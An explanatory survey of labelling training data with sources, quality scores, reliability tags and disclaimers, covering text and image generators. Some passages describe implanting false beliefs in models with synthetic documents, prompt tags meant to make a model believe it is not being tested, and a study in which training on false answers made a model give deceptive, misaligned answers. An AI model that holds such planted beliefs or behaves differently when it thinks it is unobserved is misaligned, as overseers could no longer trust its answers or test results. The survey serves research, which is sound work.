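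$$P(\text{token})=w\,P_{\text{Wikipedia}}(\text{token})+(1-w)\,P_{\text{Reddit}}(\text{token})$$

Here $w$ is the model's estimated probability that the text so far comes from a Wikipedia page. The other two terms are the predictions the model would make if it were given the source.

Suppose that 2% of Wikipedia pages and 30% of Reddit posts that mention a certain fact get it wrong. If the prompt gives no clue about the source, and the two sources are equally likely, the model gives the wrong answer $0.5\times2\%+0.5\times30\%=16\%$ of the time. If the prompt contains a few sentences of slang that make Reddit 90% likely, the error rate rises to about 27%. A Wikipedia label would lower it to 2%, whatever the style of the prompt, because the model would no longer have to infer the source from the text.

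This ideal case assumes that the model has learned each source's habits separately and relies fully on the label. The experiments with hostile prompts show that a real model does not always do so.

### Source marks and stored knowledge

A label may also affect how much a model learns. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied this with biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. Because they generated the facts at random, they could calculate how many bits of information a model had stored. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, in varied wording, and about 1 bit per parameter when each fact appeared 100 times.

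They then made seven-eighths of the training tokens junk biographies, written in the same style but about 100 million other people, so many that the model learned almost nothing about any of them. In some runs, they put a special token before every useful biography. The table compares how much useful knowledge the models stored with the amount stored after 100 exposures and no junk.

| Training text | Exposures to each useful fact | Useful knowledge stored |
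|---|---|---|
| No junk | 100 | 1 (baseline) |
| Seven-eighths junk | 100 | about 1/20 |
| Seven-eighths junk | 300 | about 1/3 |
| Seven-eighths junk | 1,000 | about 3/4 |
| Seven-eighths junk, useful text marked | 100 | about 1/2 |
| Seven-eighths junk, useful text marked | 300 | about 1 |
| Seven-eighths junk about only 1,000 people | 100 | about 1 |

With the mark, three times as much exposure to the useful facts was enough to make up for the junk, while without it even ten times as much was not fully enough. Giving every piece of junk its own special token also worked, but would be less practical because junk on the real web comes from a great many sites.

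Mohri and colleagues found that large models can train on random strings with little harm. These results seem to contradict that finding, but random strings are easy to recognise, whereas the junk biographies looked exactly like the useful ones. The special token let the model tell them apart. Junk about only 1,000 people did no damage even without the token, presumably because the model soon memorised it and had little left to learn from it.

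Allen-Zhu and Li suggest putting a web address such as wikipedia.org before every document in real training data, so that the model can learn which sites are rich in knowledge. This is plausible, but the experiment's data was much cleaner than the web's. A single token perfectly separated useful text from useless text. The facts were all fictional and counted as "useful" only because they were repeated often. A site that repeated the same false claim a hundred times would look just as rich in knowledge, and its address could help the model memorise the claim.

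### Web addresses in real pretraining

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tested source labels on real web pages. They put the site's name before each document and trained the model to predict only the document. Their main model had 1.6 billion parameters and trained on 160 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline. It averaged 56.7 on ten benchmarks, compared with 55.7 for a model trained on the same amount of text without site names. A model trained without the names needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7.

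They left the addresses out for the last 10% of training, because most users don't type a web address before a question, and a model that has always had one does badly without it. When every training document carried an address, the average score on tests without addresses was only 50.3. On a set of difficult school science questions, accuracy fell from 42.7% to 28.8%. In terms of the formula above, such a model has learned what to predict for each source, but hasn't been trained to estimate the source when it isn't given. The last phase trains it to do this. Mixing unlabelled documents in throughout training worked nearly as well, with a score of 56.4.

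This gain did not depend on the meaning of the address. Gao and colleagues replaced each site's address with a fixed random string, and the model again scored 56.7. Short topic labels written by another model gave 56.6, but producing them took about as much computing time as the pretraining itself. Labels that showed only the ending of the address, such as "org", gave 56.2. The labels seem to help during training by showing the model which documents belong together, and the groups have to be fairly narrow.

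A label's meaning does matter when a developer wants to use it to steer the finished model. Gao and colleagues put different web addresses before questions from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. The model answered 60.9% correctly after the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site, 54.7% with no address, and 53.6% after the address of 4chan's message boards. Invented addresses also worked if their words suited the task. Random strings could hardly be used this way, because developers wouldn't know which one to choose.

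They also compared addresses with stricter filtering. A model trained on the top 70% of the text, ranked by a fastText classifier, scored 56.0, lower than the model with addresses. But DCLM-Baseline had already been filtered with the same classifier, so there was little low-quality text left for a second round to remove. The result therefore supports the claim that addresses can add to filtering more strongly than the claim that they can replace it. Each model was trained only once, although the researchers estimate that chance variation between runs is small.

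### Coarse and fine quality scores

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (May 2025) found in *URLs Help, Topics Guide* that labeling text with its web address sped up training, but labeling it with a quality score did not, even though the score states the document's quality directly. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, and put a label before 90% of the text. With full web addresses, the model needed only 60 billion tokens to match the standard model's final score. Labels for topic and format did not speed up training either.

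*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, November 2025) repeated the experiment with finer labels, and this time the quality scores helped. It used the same model, dataset and amount of text, but rounded the scores differently. The first study rounded FineWeb-Edu's scores for educational value to the nearest whole number. Because the dataset leaves out pages that round to less than 3, only three labels remained, and pages that scored 2.5 and 3.4 both got a 3. The second study multiplied the original scores by ten and dropped the decimals, so these pages got 25 and 34.

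The table shows average scores on nine benchmarks. Fan and colleagues also tried putting the label after the text, so that the model had to predict it.

| Label | Before the text | After the text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Full web address | 47.7 | 46.8 |
| Quality score, 3 levels | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Quality score, about 26 levels | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| Topic and format, 576 combinations | 46.7 | 46.7 |
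| Topic and format, free wording | 47.3 | 47.3 |
| Five blank tokens, the same for every text | 47.1 | not tested |

The two studies therefore agree about coarse scores. The later one shows only that the first should not have ruled out quality scores in general. A score with three levels can carry at most about 1.6 bits of information about a document, while one with 26 levels can carry up to about 4.7. This difference also fits Gao and colleagues' finding that addresses work by sorting documents into narrow groups.

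Fine quality scores let the model match the standard one with 60 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, but the final difference was only 0.6 points. Benchmark scores rise slowly late in training, so a small improvement is equivalent to training on a lot of extra text. Adding five blank tokens, which contained no information about any document, also raised the average by 0.4 points. Fan and colleagues found that the model's attention to these tokens varied with the quality of the text, and suggest that it had learned to use them to record quality. If so, much of the benefit of quality scores may be available without scoring any documents.

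Adding a quality score to the address did not improve the model's final performance. With both an address and a fine-grained score, the model learned faster at first but finished at about the level of a model with no labels. The earlier study found that adding a coarse score to the address lowered the final average from 47.8 to 46.1.

The benefit of addresses also depended on the prompt. In the May study, when each test question came after five worked examples, the model trained with addresses scored 47.8 and the model trained without them scored 46.7. Without examples, the scores were 46.9 and 46.7. A longer prompt gives the model more clues about the kind of document it should continue, which helps when the label is missing. Fan and colleagues could not reproduce the gain that Gao and colleagues found from training with addresses and then removing them for the last phase. The two studies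 used different datasets and test software, so it is unclear which is the better guide for a new project.

### Labelled pretraining in 2026

Coarse quality labels did much better in *Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a study led by NVIDIA researchers. A language model with 30 billion parameters wrote a short critique of each document and rated the document from 1 to 5. The researchers turned the rating into one of five labels, from "low" to "high", and put the label before the document. They trained a model with 7.5 billion parameters from scratch on a mixture rich in mathematics and code. Only certain mathematics and code documents, about 15% of the data, had labels.

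The average score on eight benchmarks rose from 43.1 to 48.7. Accuracy rose from 35.8% to 50.2% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and from 32.8% to 37.7% on HumanEval. The MMLU score rose by 2.3 points, while the score on a test of school science fell by 2. The researchers estimate that the method reached the same scores with up to 2.8 times less computing power, even after counting the computing power used to produce the ratings.

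Cui and colleagues used the labels when testing the model, which is probably the most important difference from the FineWeb-Edu experiments. Without a label in the prompt, their models did about as well as ordinary ones. Fan and colleagues mostly tested without labels, and when they asked for the top quality score, the average rose only from 46.6 to 47.0. But their three levels covered only pages that had already passed a filter, while the five levels in Cui and colleagues' newer study covered the whole range. Cui and colleagues also found that labels worked best on mathematics and code, and that ratings of ordinary web pages were noisier.

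Some of the gain may come from material that resembles the tests. When the researchers labelled the whole mixture for a partly trained model, its GSM8K accuracy rose from 29.7% to 68.5%. The mixture included GSM8K's practice problems, and the researchers think the labels reinforced them. The study also compared labelling with ordinary training but not with filtering, so a model trained on only the highly rated documents might have done as well.

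Replacing the five labels with the full critiques raised the average by another 2.6 points, to 55.7, in the same partly trained model, although accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems fell by 5 points. Training on critiques also lets a developer describe the desired text in a sentence instead of choosing one of the five labels.

An ordinary label is part of the text, so later text can outweigh it. Castillo and colleagues address this by giving labels their own channel. For each stretch of about 256 tokens, they list which of 844 features are present or absent. The features come from an analysis of another model's internal activity, so nobody has to decide in advance which qualities will matter. One network processes the features and passes the result to a second network, which generates the text. Information can't flow the other way, so nothing in a prompt can change the label.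 Their 3-billion-parameter model resisted hostile prompts much better than a popular model of similar size and was about as easy to steer, despite training on less than 5% as much text.

*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) instead puts the label at the end of each segment. A small classifier marks segments of the pretraining text as safe or unsafe, and the training text stops after an unsafe mark. The model learns to write these marks itself and to stop when it has produced something unsafe. The user doesn't have to supply the right label, but the model can mark a segment as unsafe only after writing it.

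### What the label records

All these methods steer a model towards whatever the label recorded in training, which may differ from what the developer intended. The personal-data detector in Korbak and colleagues' experiment counted names of people, places and organisations. "Marie Curie worked in Paris" would count against a text, so the good token partly meant text without such names. Models trained with their label for tidy code wrote tidier programs that solved fewer problems. Cui and colleagues suspect that conventional code was mistaken for good code in their ratings.

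Ratings that include accuracy have the same weakness if the rater cannot check the facts or judges each text in isolation. Cui and colleagues told the rating model that all claims in a good text should be correct. One of their example documents explains how to simplify a fraction with a missing denominator, and concludes that the answer depends on the denominator. The rating model gave it 5 out of 5 for both accuracy and educational value. Nothing in the document is wrong, but a model that learned to write like this would be little use to a student.

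Source labels can go wrong in a similar way. Fan and colleagues had their model complete the phrase "Paris is known for" after the address of a medical news site. The completion described the city's medical excellence and credited Paris with the discovery of insulin and X-rays, which were actually discovered in Toronto and Würzburg. The address gave the text the subject and tone of medical news without making it accurate.

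Strengthening a label can make this worse. Fan and colleagues compared the model's predictions with and without the label, and exaggerated the difference:

$$p_{\text{guided}}(x)\;\propto\;p(x\mid\varnothing)\left(\frac{p(x\mid \text{label})}{p(x\mid\varnothing)}\right)^{\gamma}$$

Here $\varnothing$ means no label. With $\gamma=1$, the formula gives the ordinary labelled prediction. With $\gamma=2$, a word that the label makes twice as likely gets four times its unlabelled weight, before the probabilities are rescaled. When the researchers asked for a fashion blog with $\gamma=2$, the model wrote that Julius Caesar was assassinated because of his taste in makeup.

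A label based on votes would steer a model towards popular text, whether or not it is correct. Suppose a forum has 1,000 answers to medical questions, of which 600 are correct. A fifth of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones get enough votes for a "popular" label. The popular answers would then include 120 correct and 200 wrong ones, so a model that had learned the labels perfectly would be right only 37.5% of the time when asked for a popular answer. It would be right about 71% of the time when asked for an unpopular one, because 480 of the 680 unpopular answers are correct. If voters favoured correct answers instead, the popular answers would be more accurate.

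Even in the bad case, the label has an advantage over a filter that keeps only popular answers. The filter would remove 480 of the 600 correct answers, and a developer who noticed the mistake would have to train the model again. With labels, the developer could simply ask for something else. (A label that says a claim is false is a different matter, since the model still reads the claim.)

None of these experiments used votes as labels, and they provide little evidence about popular errors. The closest evidence is Gao and colleagues' result on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. The model trained with web addresses scored 38.5, and the standard model scored 35.2. But stricter filtering and 50% more training text each raised the score to 37.8, so the improvement may have little to do with sources. To measure a label's effect on accuracy, a developer can prepend each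 version of the label to a few hundred questions with known answers, including some that people often get wrong, and count the correct replies.

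## Labels that mark a source as unreliable or a claim as false

A warning that a claim is false is harder to make work than a "bad" token in front of an insult, which marks a way of writing. Suppose a developer puts such a warning above a web page that says to bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The model still learns to predict "450" after the warning, so the warning works only if the model keeps answering 350°F when the warning is absent.

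A model may recognise a warning in a prompt but still learn a claim just as readily from training text that carries a warning. When it answers a prompt, it can weigh the warning against the claim, but in training it only has to predict the text. Researchers say a model "believes" a claim if it treats the claim as true in its answers, including answers to related questions.

### Warnings in a prompt

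Models differ in how much they respond to warnings in a prompt. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a wrong hint and told them that the hint's source was right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. Gemma followed the hint in 1.3% of cases when the stated figure was 20% and in 58.6% when it was 90%. GPT-5.4 followed it in 7% to 10% of cases, whatever the stated figure. Either pattern could be reasonable, because a source that is usually right deserves some trust, but a model may also have good reason to trust its own answer.

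*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) included some prompts with a prediction from a source described as correct 0% of the time, so the predicted option had to be wrong. Both models became more likely to choose it anyway. Models make similar errors with negation. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) report in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* that when a question was negated, recent models repeated their original answer in 37% to 71% of cases, for example by naming Madrid as a city that is not the capital of Spain.

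Models also treat some sources as more credible than others. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), 13 models given conflicting claims ranked the sources in much the same order, though repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse the preference. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models are more sensitive to a source's popularity than to its reliability. These experiments all measure how models treat sources in a prompt, so they can't show whether models learn less during training from the sources they treat as less credible.

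### Learning which source to trust

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested whether a source's past reliability affects how much a model learns from it. The "sources" were two tags, each a random six-character string, so the model had no reason to prefer either at the start. They replaced the names of famous people with invented aliases such as "xyz" and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model in two stages.

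The first stage contained about 1,000 definitions with each tag, such as one stating that xyz is Cleopatra, and separate questions and answers about the same aliases. The answers always matched the definitions tagged as reliable, so they described xyz as a queen. They never matched those tagged as unreliable. For example, a definition might state that abc is Socrates, while the answers said that abc lived in the UK. The model could therefore predict the answers better by using the definitions with the reliable tag and ignoring the others.

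The second stage contained only definitions of new aliases for other people. Some had the reliable tag and some the unreliable one, but there were no questions and answers, so nothing in this stage rewarded the model for relying on one tag more than the other. The researchers then asked the model about the new aliases and marked an answer correct if it fitted the definition, whichever tag the definition had. The model did better on aliases whose definitions had the reliable tag. It had learned more from those definitions because of how reliable each tag had been earlier.

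Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe the effect as small but significant over 20 runs. The gap was larger when they asked the model directly whom an alias stood for. On those questions, however, the model did even better with a third tag it had never seen, which they could not explain. When they merged the two stages into one, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the new one.

They also varied how reliable the tags were. When the tags carried no information about which definitions were right, the model treated definitions with either tag alike, and the difference grew as the tags became more informative. At 95% reliability, the model learned wrong definitions with the reliable tag better than right definitions with the unreliable one, even though the training questions contradicted the wrong definitions. A model can therefore learn mistakes more readily from a source that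 is usually right.

The discount seems to happen during learning. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activity while it answered questions, and the classifiers could not identify which tag an alias had appeared with. The model is therefore unlikely to be retrieving the tag and using it to determine whether to apply the definition. The researchers also compared gradients, the directions in which training examples push the parameters. After the first stage, the gradients of definitions with the reliable tag were closer to those of the matching questions and answers than those with the unreliable tag were, so learning the reliably tagged definitions would also help with the questions. The researchers think this is part of the explanation, but they don't claim to have a complete one.

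A year earlier, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) tested a much larger model, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, in *Taken out of context*. They invented 60 chatbots and wrote two conflicting descriptions of each, one from "TechNews" and one from "BusinessNews". For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included descriptions with no source, which agreed with one of the two outlets. If TechNews was 75% reliable, for example, these descriptions would agree with TechNews for 30 of the chatbots and with BusinessNews for 10. They then asked the model what the other 20 chatbots did.

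| How often TechNews was right in training | How often the model gave TechNews's version |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

The third row is the most informative. A model that copied the outlets in proportion to their accuracy would have given TechNews's version 75% of the time, but GPT-3 gave it 92% of the time. It had apparently learned which outlet was more reliable and nearly always followed it. However, the test forced a choice between two accounts, so it doesn't show how much the model had learned from BusinessNews. The model also only had to recall what each chatbot did. When Berglund and colleagues tried to get it to behave like the chatbot that the more reliable source described, the early results were inconclusive.

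Both experiments are old for this field and used artificial data. Krasheninnikov and colleagues repeated theirs with models of up to 7 billion parameters and found that the effect first became noticeable at 1 billion and grew with model size. That is a reason to expect the effect in today's models, but the later evidence from larger models comes from different tests.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) looked for a related effect in Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on documents supporting a false claim, in versions where the people and institutions mentioned were well known, invented or missing. This made no clear difference to how strongly the model believed the claim. The result doesn't contradict the earlier ones, because nothing in the training data showed whether these institutions had been right about anything else. It suggests that mentioning a respected name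 has little effect when every document supports the claim.

### Warnings on false documents

Slocum and colleagues mainly studied how deeply a model can come to believe a false claim. For each claim, they had a language model write 40,000 documents that treated the claim as true, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama on the mixture. For most claims, the fine-tuned model gave the false answer even after being told that its training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles.

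Some claims were more plausible than others. An "egregious" one was that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, which contradicts basic physics. A subtle one was that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. Others concerned recent events, such as a golfer's supposed refusal to join a new league.

The researchers then put a warning at the top of every false document. The short version said that the document was synthetic and that someone had inserted it into training data to make language models "believe something false". A longer version also summarised the false account and identified its untrue parts. Both warnings weakened the models' belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones. A more conspicuous warning, which called the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan", did no better, and neither did warnings placed in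 conversations instead of documents.

The models understood the warnings. When asked whether the documents were trustworthy, they easily identified them as false. Llama also rated many of the documents without warnings as obviously artificial, but still believed them after training. Slocum and colleagues offer two explanations. During training, the model may not use its ability to spot false documents, or it may notice that they are false and learn the claim anyway. Their experiments can't establish which is correct.

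A different kind of label did change some of the model's behaviour. In the standard procedure, every false document began with a short marker that the model was never trained to predict. Without this marker, the trained model tended to bring up the false claim in unrelated conversations. Adding the marker made this much less common, but the model still gave the false answer when asked about the subject. A developer who checked only how often a model brings up a false claim unprompted could therefore wrongly conclude that a label had worked.

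### Instructions to pretend

Slocum and colleagues had more success when they trained the model on conversations that each began with an instruction to act as if a false account were true. The instruction set out the account and stated that it was false. When they removed the instruction after training and asked about the claim, the model no longer believed it.

This experiment changed both the wording and the format, so they ran further versions to separate the two.

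| Training text | With a warning | With an instruction to pretend |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker belief in egregious claims only | No belief in egregious claims, and weaker belief in others on one test |
| Conversations | Weaker belief in egregious claims only | No belief in any kind of claim |

The instruction to pretend evidently helped in both formats, but it prevented belief completely only in conversations. Slocum and colleagues suggest, without having tested it directly, that the instruction put the model into a kind of role-play, and that training then changed how it plays that role without changing its ordinary answers. A simpler possibility is that a chat model can already play along with a user, so the instruction made the false answers easy to predict. Training changes a model less when its predictions are already good.

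An instruction to pretend is also of limited use in pretraining, where most of the text is documents. A developer would first have to turn each false page into a conversation, and to know what was false in it.

### Facts under a tag

Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried nearly the opposite in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, published in November. They wanted a model that believes whatever a developer writes under a special tag in the prompt. Safety testers could then check how the model behaves when it believes, for instance, that it isn't being tested, without training a new model for every false belief.

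They trained models with about 8 billion parameters on documents about thousands of false facts, stating each fact under the tag before the document that relied on it. Then they put new facts under the tag and counted how often the model used them as its own knowledge and didn't mention the prompt. On simple questions, the original model did this 9% of the time. This rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, which probably made the task easier. The belief was weaker than in models trained on a single claim, and the model dropped it more often when a user objected.

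The most useful result on labels comes from a side experiment that varied the learning rate, the size of each training step. At the lowest of three rates, the model treated the false facts as true when the tag was present, but was no more likely than before to do so when it was absent. At two and four times that rate, it treated them as true even without the tag. A label can therefore keep false claims from affecting a model's answers when the label is absent, but this may depend on the learning rate.

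The full training mixture also contained ordinary requests with no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant fact under the tag, all paired with the original model's answers. These examples showed the model how to answer when the tag didn't apply. Slocum and colleagues' training data included documents with warnings but no comparable examples, apart from web pages mostly about other subjects.

### Wider effects of training on falsehoods

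A warning might let a model keep its true belief while it learns to write the false claim, but this could cause a different problem. In *Knowingly Wrong* (November 2026), Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model on wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. The answers ranged from slightly wrong to absurd. They then asked the model unrelated questions and counted the misaligned answers, which show harmful or deceptive tendencies.

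For mathematics, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4% after training on the mildest errors to over 60% after training on the worst. The model's general abilities barely declined. It gave wrong answers to new mathematics questions, but in multiple-choice tests it still assigned higher probabilities to the right answers. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues think the misalignment is caused by this conflict between the model's answers and what it still represents as true. Their evidence is mostly a correlation, though the correlation appears in all four subjects.

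They then tested single false facts about 12 recent events, using two kinds of prompt to generate the training answers. In the "instructed" version, they told the model writing the answers to assert the false fact and never admit it was false. In the "immersive" version, they gave it a coherent story in which the fact was true. They deleted the prompts before training, so the model being trained saw only questions and false answers.

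The instructed version caused more misalignment than the immersive version for 11 of the 12 facts. Models trained on the immersive version mostly came to believe the false fact, while those trained on the instructed version more often kept some belief in the true one. Within the instructed version, models that believed the true fact more strongly were more misaligned (correlation 0.96). Ordinary screening would have missed the danger, because a safety classifier that caught most of a collection of harmful medical and financial advice flagged at most 2.2% of the false-fact data.

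These models trained on question-and-answer pairs in which every answer on the subject was false, so the results don't show that a few false pages in a pretraining corpus would make a model deceitful. The researchers haven't tested training on documents, full pretraining, or whether a visible explanation in the training prompt, such as an instruction to pretend, would prevent the wider effects. Developers still have a reason to check more than whether a model retains the truth, because the models that retained it while stating the falsehood did worst.

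### Why a learned tag might work better than a disclaimer

The tags in the earlier experiments came with evidence, unlike the disclaimers. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' training data included many questions and answers for which relying on statements with the unreliable tag led to bad predictions. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes this kind of learning as an inference, in which the source's reliability is the hypothesis that best explains why its statements agree or disagree with other training data. A disclaimer only asserts that a document is false, and the model still has to predict the document. A model that treats the claim as true everywhere can do this as well as one that repeats it only after a disclaimer, so the new training data doesn't favour the second model unless other text gives the true version.

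This would also explain why disclaimers helped with egregious claims. The model had already learned a lot that conflicts with a new law of gravity, and that conflict could have led it to confine the claim to the marked documents. It had learned much less about the chemistry of Roman concrete. The explanation fits the results, but none of these studies tested it by adding true, unmarked documents to a set of false, marked ones.

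The number of different claims probably matters too. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained their model on about 1,000 definitions per tag, while Slocum and colleagues put their disclaimer on thousands of documents about one claim at a time. A model can't learn what a disclaimer means in general from a single case. Sutradhar and Roger's results support this, since adding more facts kept improving the tag's effect on new facts, while going beyond 100 documents per fact helped little.

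The number of documents may explain part of the disagreement. The learned tags had a small effect, and a disclaimer might too. Slocum and colleagues found that belief usually appeared after between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and that egregious claims benefited from more. Suppose a disclaimer removed three-quarters of each document's influence. The 40,000 marked documents would then have the influence of 10,000 unmarked ones, which is still enough to establish a plausible claim but might be too few for an egregious one, matching the pattern they observed. This is also a hypothesis, and they could test it by repeating the experiment with 2,000 marked documents.

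One small result suggests that familiar words are not enough by themselves. Krasheninnikov and colleagues skipped the first stage in one run and used "is" and "is not" as the tags. The model learned the "is" statements better than the "is not" statements when tested on whom an alias stood for, but not when tested on details such as the person's country. To compare the two kinds of label fairly, a researcher could put a plain-language disclaimer on thousands of false claims, supply the true answers elsewhere in the data, and test whether the model learns less from new claims with the same disclaimer.

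Even if this worked, it would suit mixed sources better than documents already known to be false, which a developer can remove. A forum that is right 70% of the time contains a lot worth learning, and the model could learn for itself how reliable text under the forum's name tends to be. But it can learn this only from how well the source agrees with the rest of the training data. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that a model could therefore learn to treat conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings as reliable if enough of the data supports them. A website that corrects popular myths would contradict much of the other text on its subjects, so a model might learn to treat the site's name like the unreliable tag.

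## Aesthetic scores and quality tags in image generators

Developers of image generators also use classifiers, votes, labels and rewards, but they openly select for appeal, because most people who ask for a picture want an attractive one. An attractive picture can still show a hand with six fingers, gibberish on a shop sign, or three cats when the prompt asked for two. A score computed from the picture alone can't detect a mismatch with the prompt. It can penalise bad hands or gibberish, but only if the people whose ratings it was built on did too.

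### The LAION aesthetic predictor

The best-known aesthetic score comes from LAION, a non-profit organisation that collected links to 5.86 billion captioned images on the web. As its founder Schuhmann explains in *LAION-Aesthetics* (2022), the score predicts how much people would say they like an image, from 1 to 10. CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with captions, first summarises the image as a list of numbers, $z$. The predictor then computes

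$$s=w\cdot z+b$$

where the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ come from training on people's ratings. Schuhmann also tried more complex networks. Some predicted the ratings slightly more accurately, but he chose this simple one because he preferred the look of the images it ranked highly.

Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, traced the ratings to three collections. (Schuhmann gives somewhat different sizes for the two smaller ones.)

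| Collection | Images | Average ratings per image | Who rated them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530 photographs | 210 | Members of an online photography competition |
| SAC | 146,372 AI-generated images | 1.2 | 294 AI enthusiasts |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 web images | 1.5 | 18 AI enthusiasts |

The photographers in the largest collection voted on entries to competitions with set themes, so their votes are comparable only within a theme. Entries on themes such as fear tended to get lower scores, and a predictor trained on the averages may have learned to give lower scores to frightening subjects. Averaging also hides disagreement among voters, and the photographs that divided them were often unconventional. In the other two collections, most images had only one rating, and 50 people supplied 87% of the ratings in SAC.

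Schuhmann used the predictor to score LAION's 2.37 billion images with English captions. About 600 million scored at least 5, 12 million at least 6, and 625,000 at least 6.5. Raising the threshold from 5 to 6.5 reduces the share of images kept from about 25% to 0.03%.

Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in 2022, used the looser threshold only after a first stage of training without one. According to the *Stable Diffusion* page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, version 1-1 was trained for 431,000 steps on images of any score. Version 1-2 continued for 515,000 steps on images that scored above 5, were at least 512 pixels on each side, and were unlikely to have a watermark. Comparing the two versions can't isolate the effect of the aesthetic threshold, because version 1-2 also had more than twice as much training in total.

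### What the predictor keeps and drops

Taylor and colleagues audited the predictor in January 2026 on LAION's images, along with 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art and 81,444 from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of mostly modern Western art. They mostly examined the 6.5 threshold, which researchers often use to define high quality.

| Type of art | Images | Median score | Images scoring 6.5 or more |
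|---|---|---|---|
| Museum: European paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 35 |
| Museum: photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 15 |
| Museum: Asian art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 60 |
| Museum: European sculpture and decorative arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 1 |
| Museum: Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 |
| Museum: Islamic art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 0 |
| Museum: Greek and Roman art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 0 |
| WikiArt: cityscapes | 4,602 | 5.97 | 539 |
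| WikiArt: portraits | 14,112 | 5.90 | 693 |
| WikiArt: abstract paintings | 4,968 | 4.94 | 0 |

Only 177 museum images scored 6.5 or higher. Nearly all were paintings, prints and photographs by Western or Japanese artists, and 55 were by the Japanese printmakers Hokusai and Hiroshige. On WikiArt, 208 of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, a French painter of city scenes, scored that high, compared with one of 762 by Picasso and none of 479 by Dalí.

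Taylor and colleagues describe this as an imperial taste but acknowledge that a preference for flat, realistic pictures may explain part of it. That preference seems to explain a large part, because in the museum's figures European sculpture and decorative arts scored about the same as art from Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania, and Greek and Roman art scored lowest of all. A photograph of a vase on a grey background apparently scores badly wherever the vase comes from. Either way, a culture known mainly for its objects loses most of its pictures from the training set.

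The audit's evidence on people comes from captions. Captions of images that scored at least 6.5 mentioned women more often, and men and LGBTQ+ people less often, than captions of all LAION images that scored at least 4.5. They also mentioned Hindus, Buddhists and Christians more often, and Jews and Muslims less often. In the higher-scoring group, "woman" or "women" appeared in 15,706 captions, "lesbian" in 20 and "transgender" in nine. Word searches are a crude way to count people, however, because captions rarely state that someone is white, and a search for "white" also finds white dresses and white walls.

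Stable Diffusion's threshold of 5 was much milder, but more than half of the museum's Asian and Islamic art would still fail, as would more than half of WikiArt's abstract paintings. More than half of the museum's European paintings and photographs would pass. The audit measures how the filter changes a dataset. Taylor and colleagues didn't train any generators, so they didn't test how much the filter changes the pictures a model can make.

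They also found that researchers often use the same predictor to evaluate generated images. A model trained on images that the predictor scored highly should do well on such a test, even if people with other tastes would not like its pictures.

### How votes become "masterpiece"

Many anime generators use visible labels called quality tags, which work much like the good and bad tokens that Korbak and colleagues put into text. The tags often come from Danbooru, a website whose users upload anime pictures, describe them with tags and vote on them. In *Illustrious*, Park, Koh and colleagues (2024) trained the first version of their generator on 7.5 million of these pictures. They ranked them by score and labeled each range with words.

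| Position in the ranking | Tag in the caption |
|---|---|
| Bottom 8% | worst quality |
| Next 12% | bad quality |
| Next 40% | average quality |
| Next 22% | good quality |
| Next 10% | best quality |
| Top 8% | masterpiece |

Typical scores had changed over the years and differed between tame and explicit pictures, so Park and colleagues set the ranges with a moving window instead of fixed cut-offs. This corrects some distortions in raw vote counts, but a picture of a popular character can still get more votes than an equally good picture of an obscure one.

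Quality tags let developers train a model on weak pictures without making it imitate them by default. Park and colleagues removed only a few problematic images and kept comics and crude drawings that other developers often discard, so their model can draw in the style of a simple paint program on request. But the prompt "a knight" doesn't specify quality, and the model has learned what knights look like at every level of quality. *Captioning and prompting primer for V7*, a guide to another generator, makes the same point about a user who asks for a picture of a girl without specifying that it should be nice-looking anime.

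The word "masterpiece" also brings in everything else that voters liked. Suppose that 20% of knight pictures have dramatic lighting. If 16% of the dramatically lit pictures are tagged "masterpiece", compared with 6% of the others, then 40% of the "masterpiece" knights have dramatic lighting. A model that had learned the tags perfectly would show dramatic lighting twice as often when asked for a "masterpiece" knight as it appears in knight pictures overall, even if the prompt didn't mention lighting.

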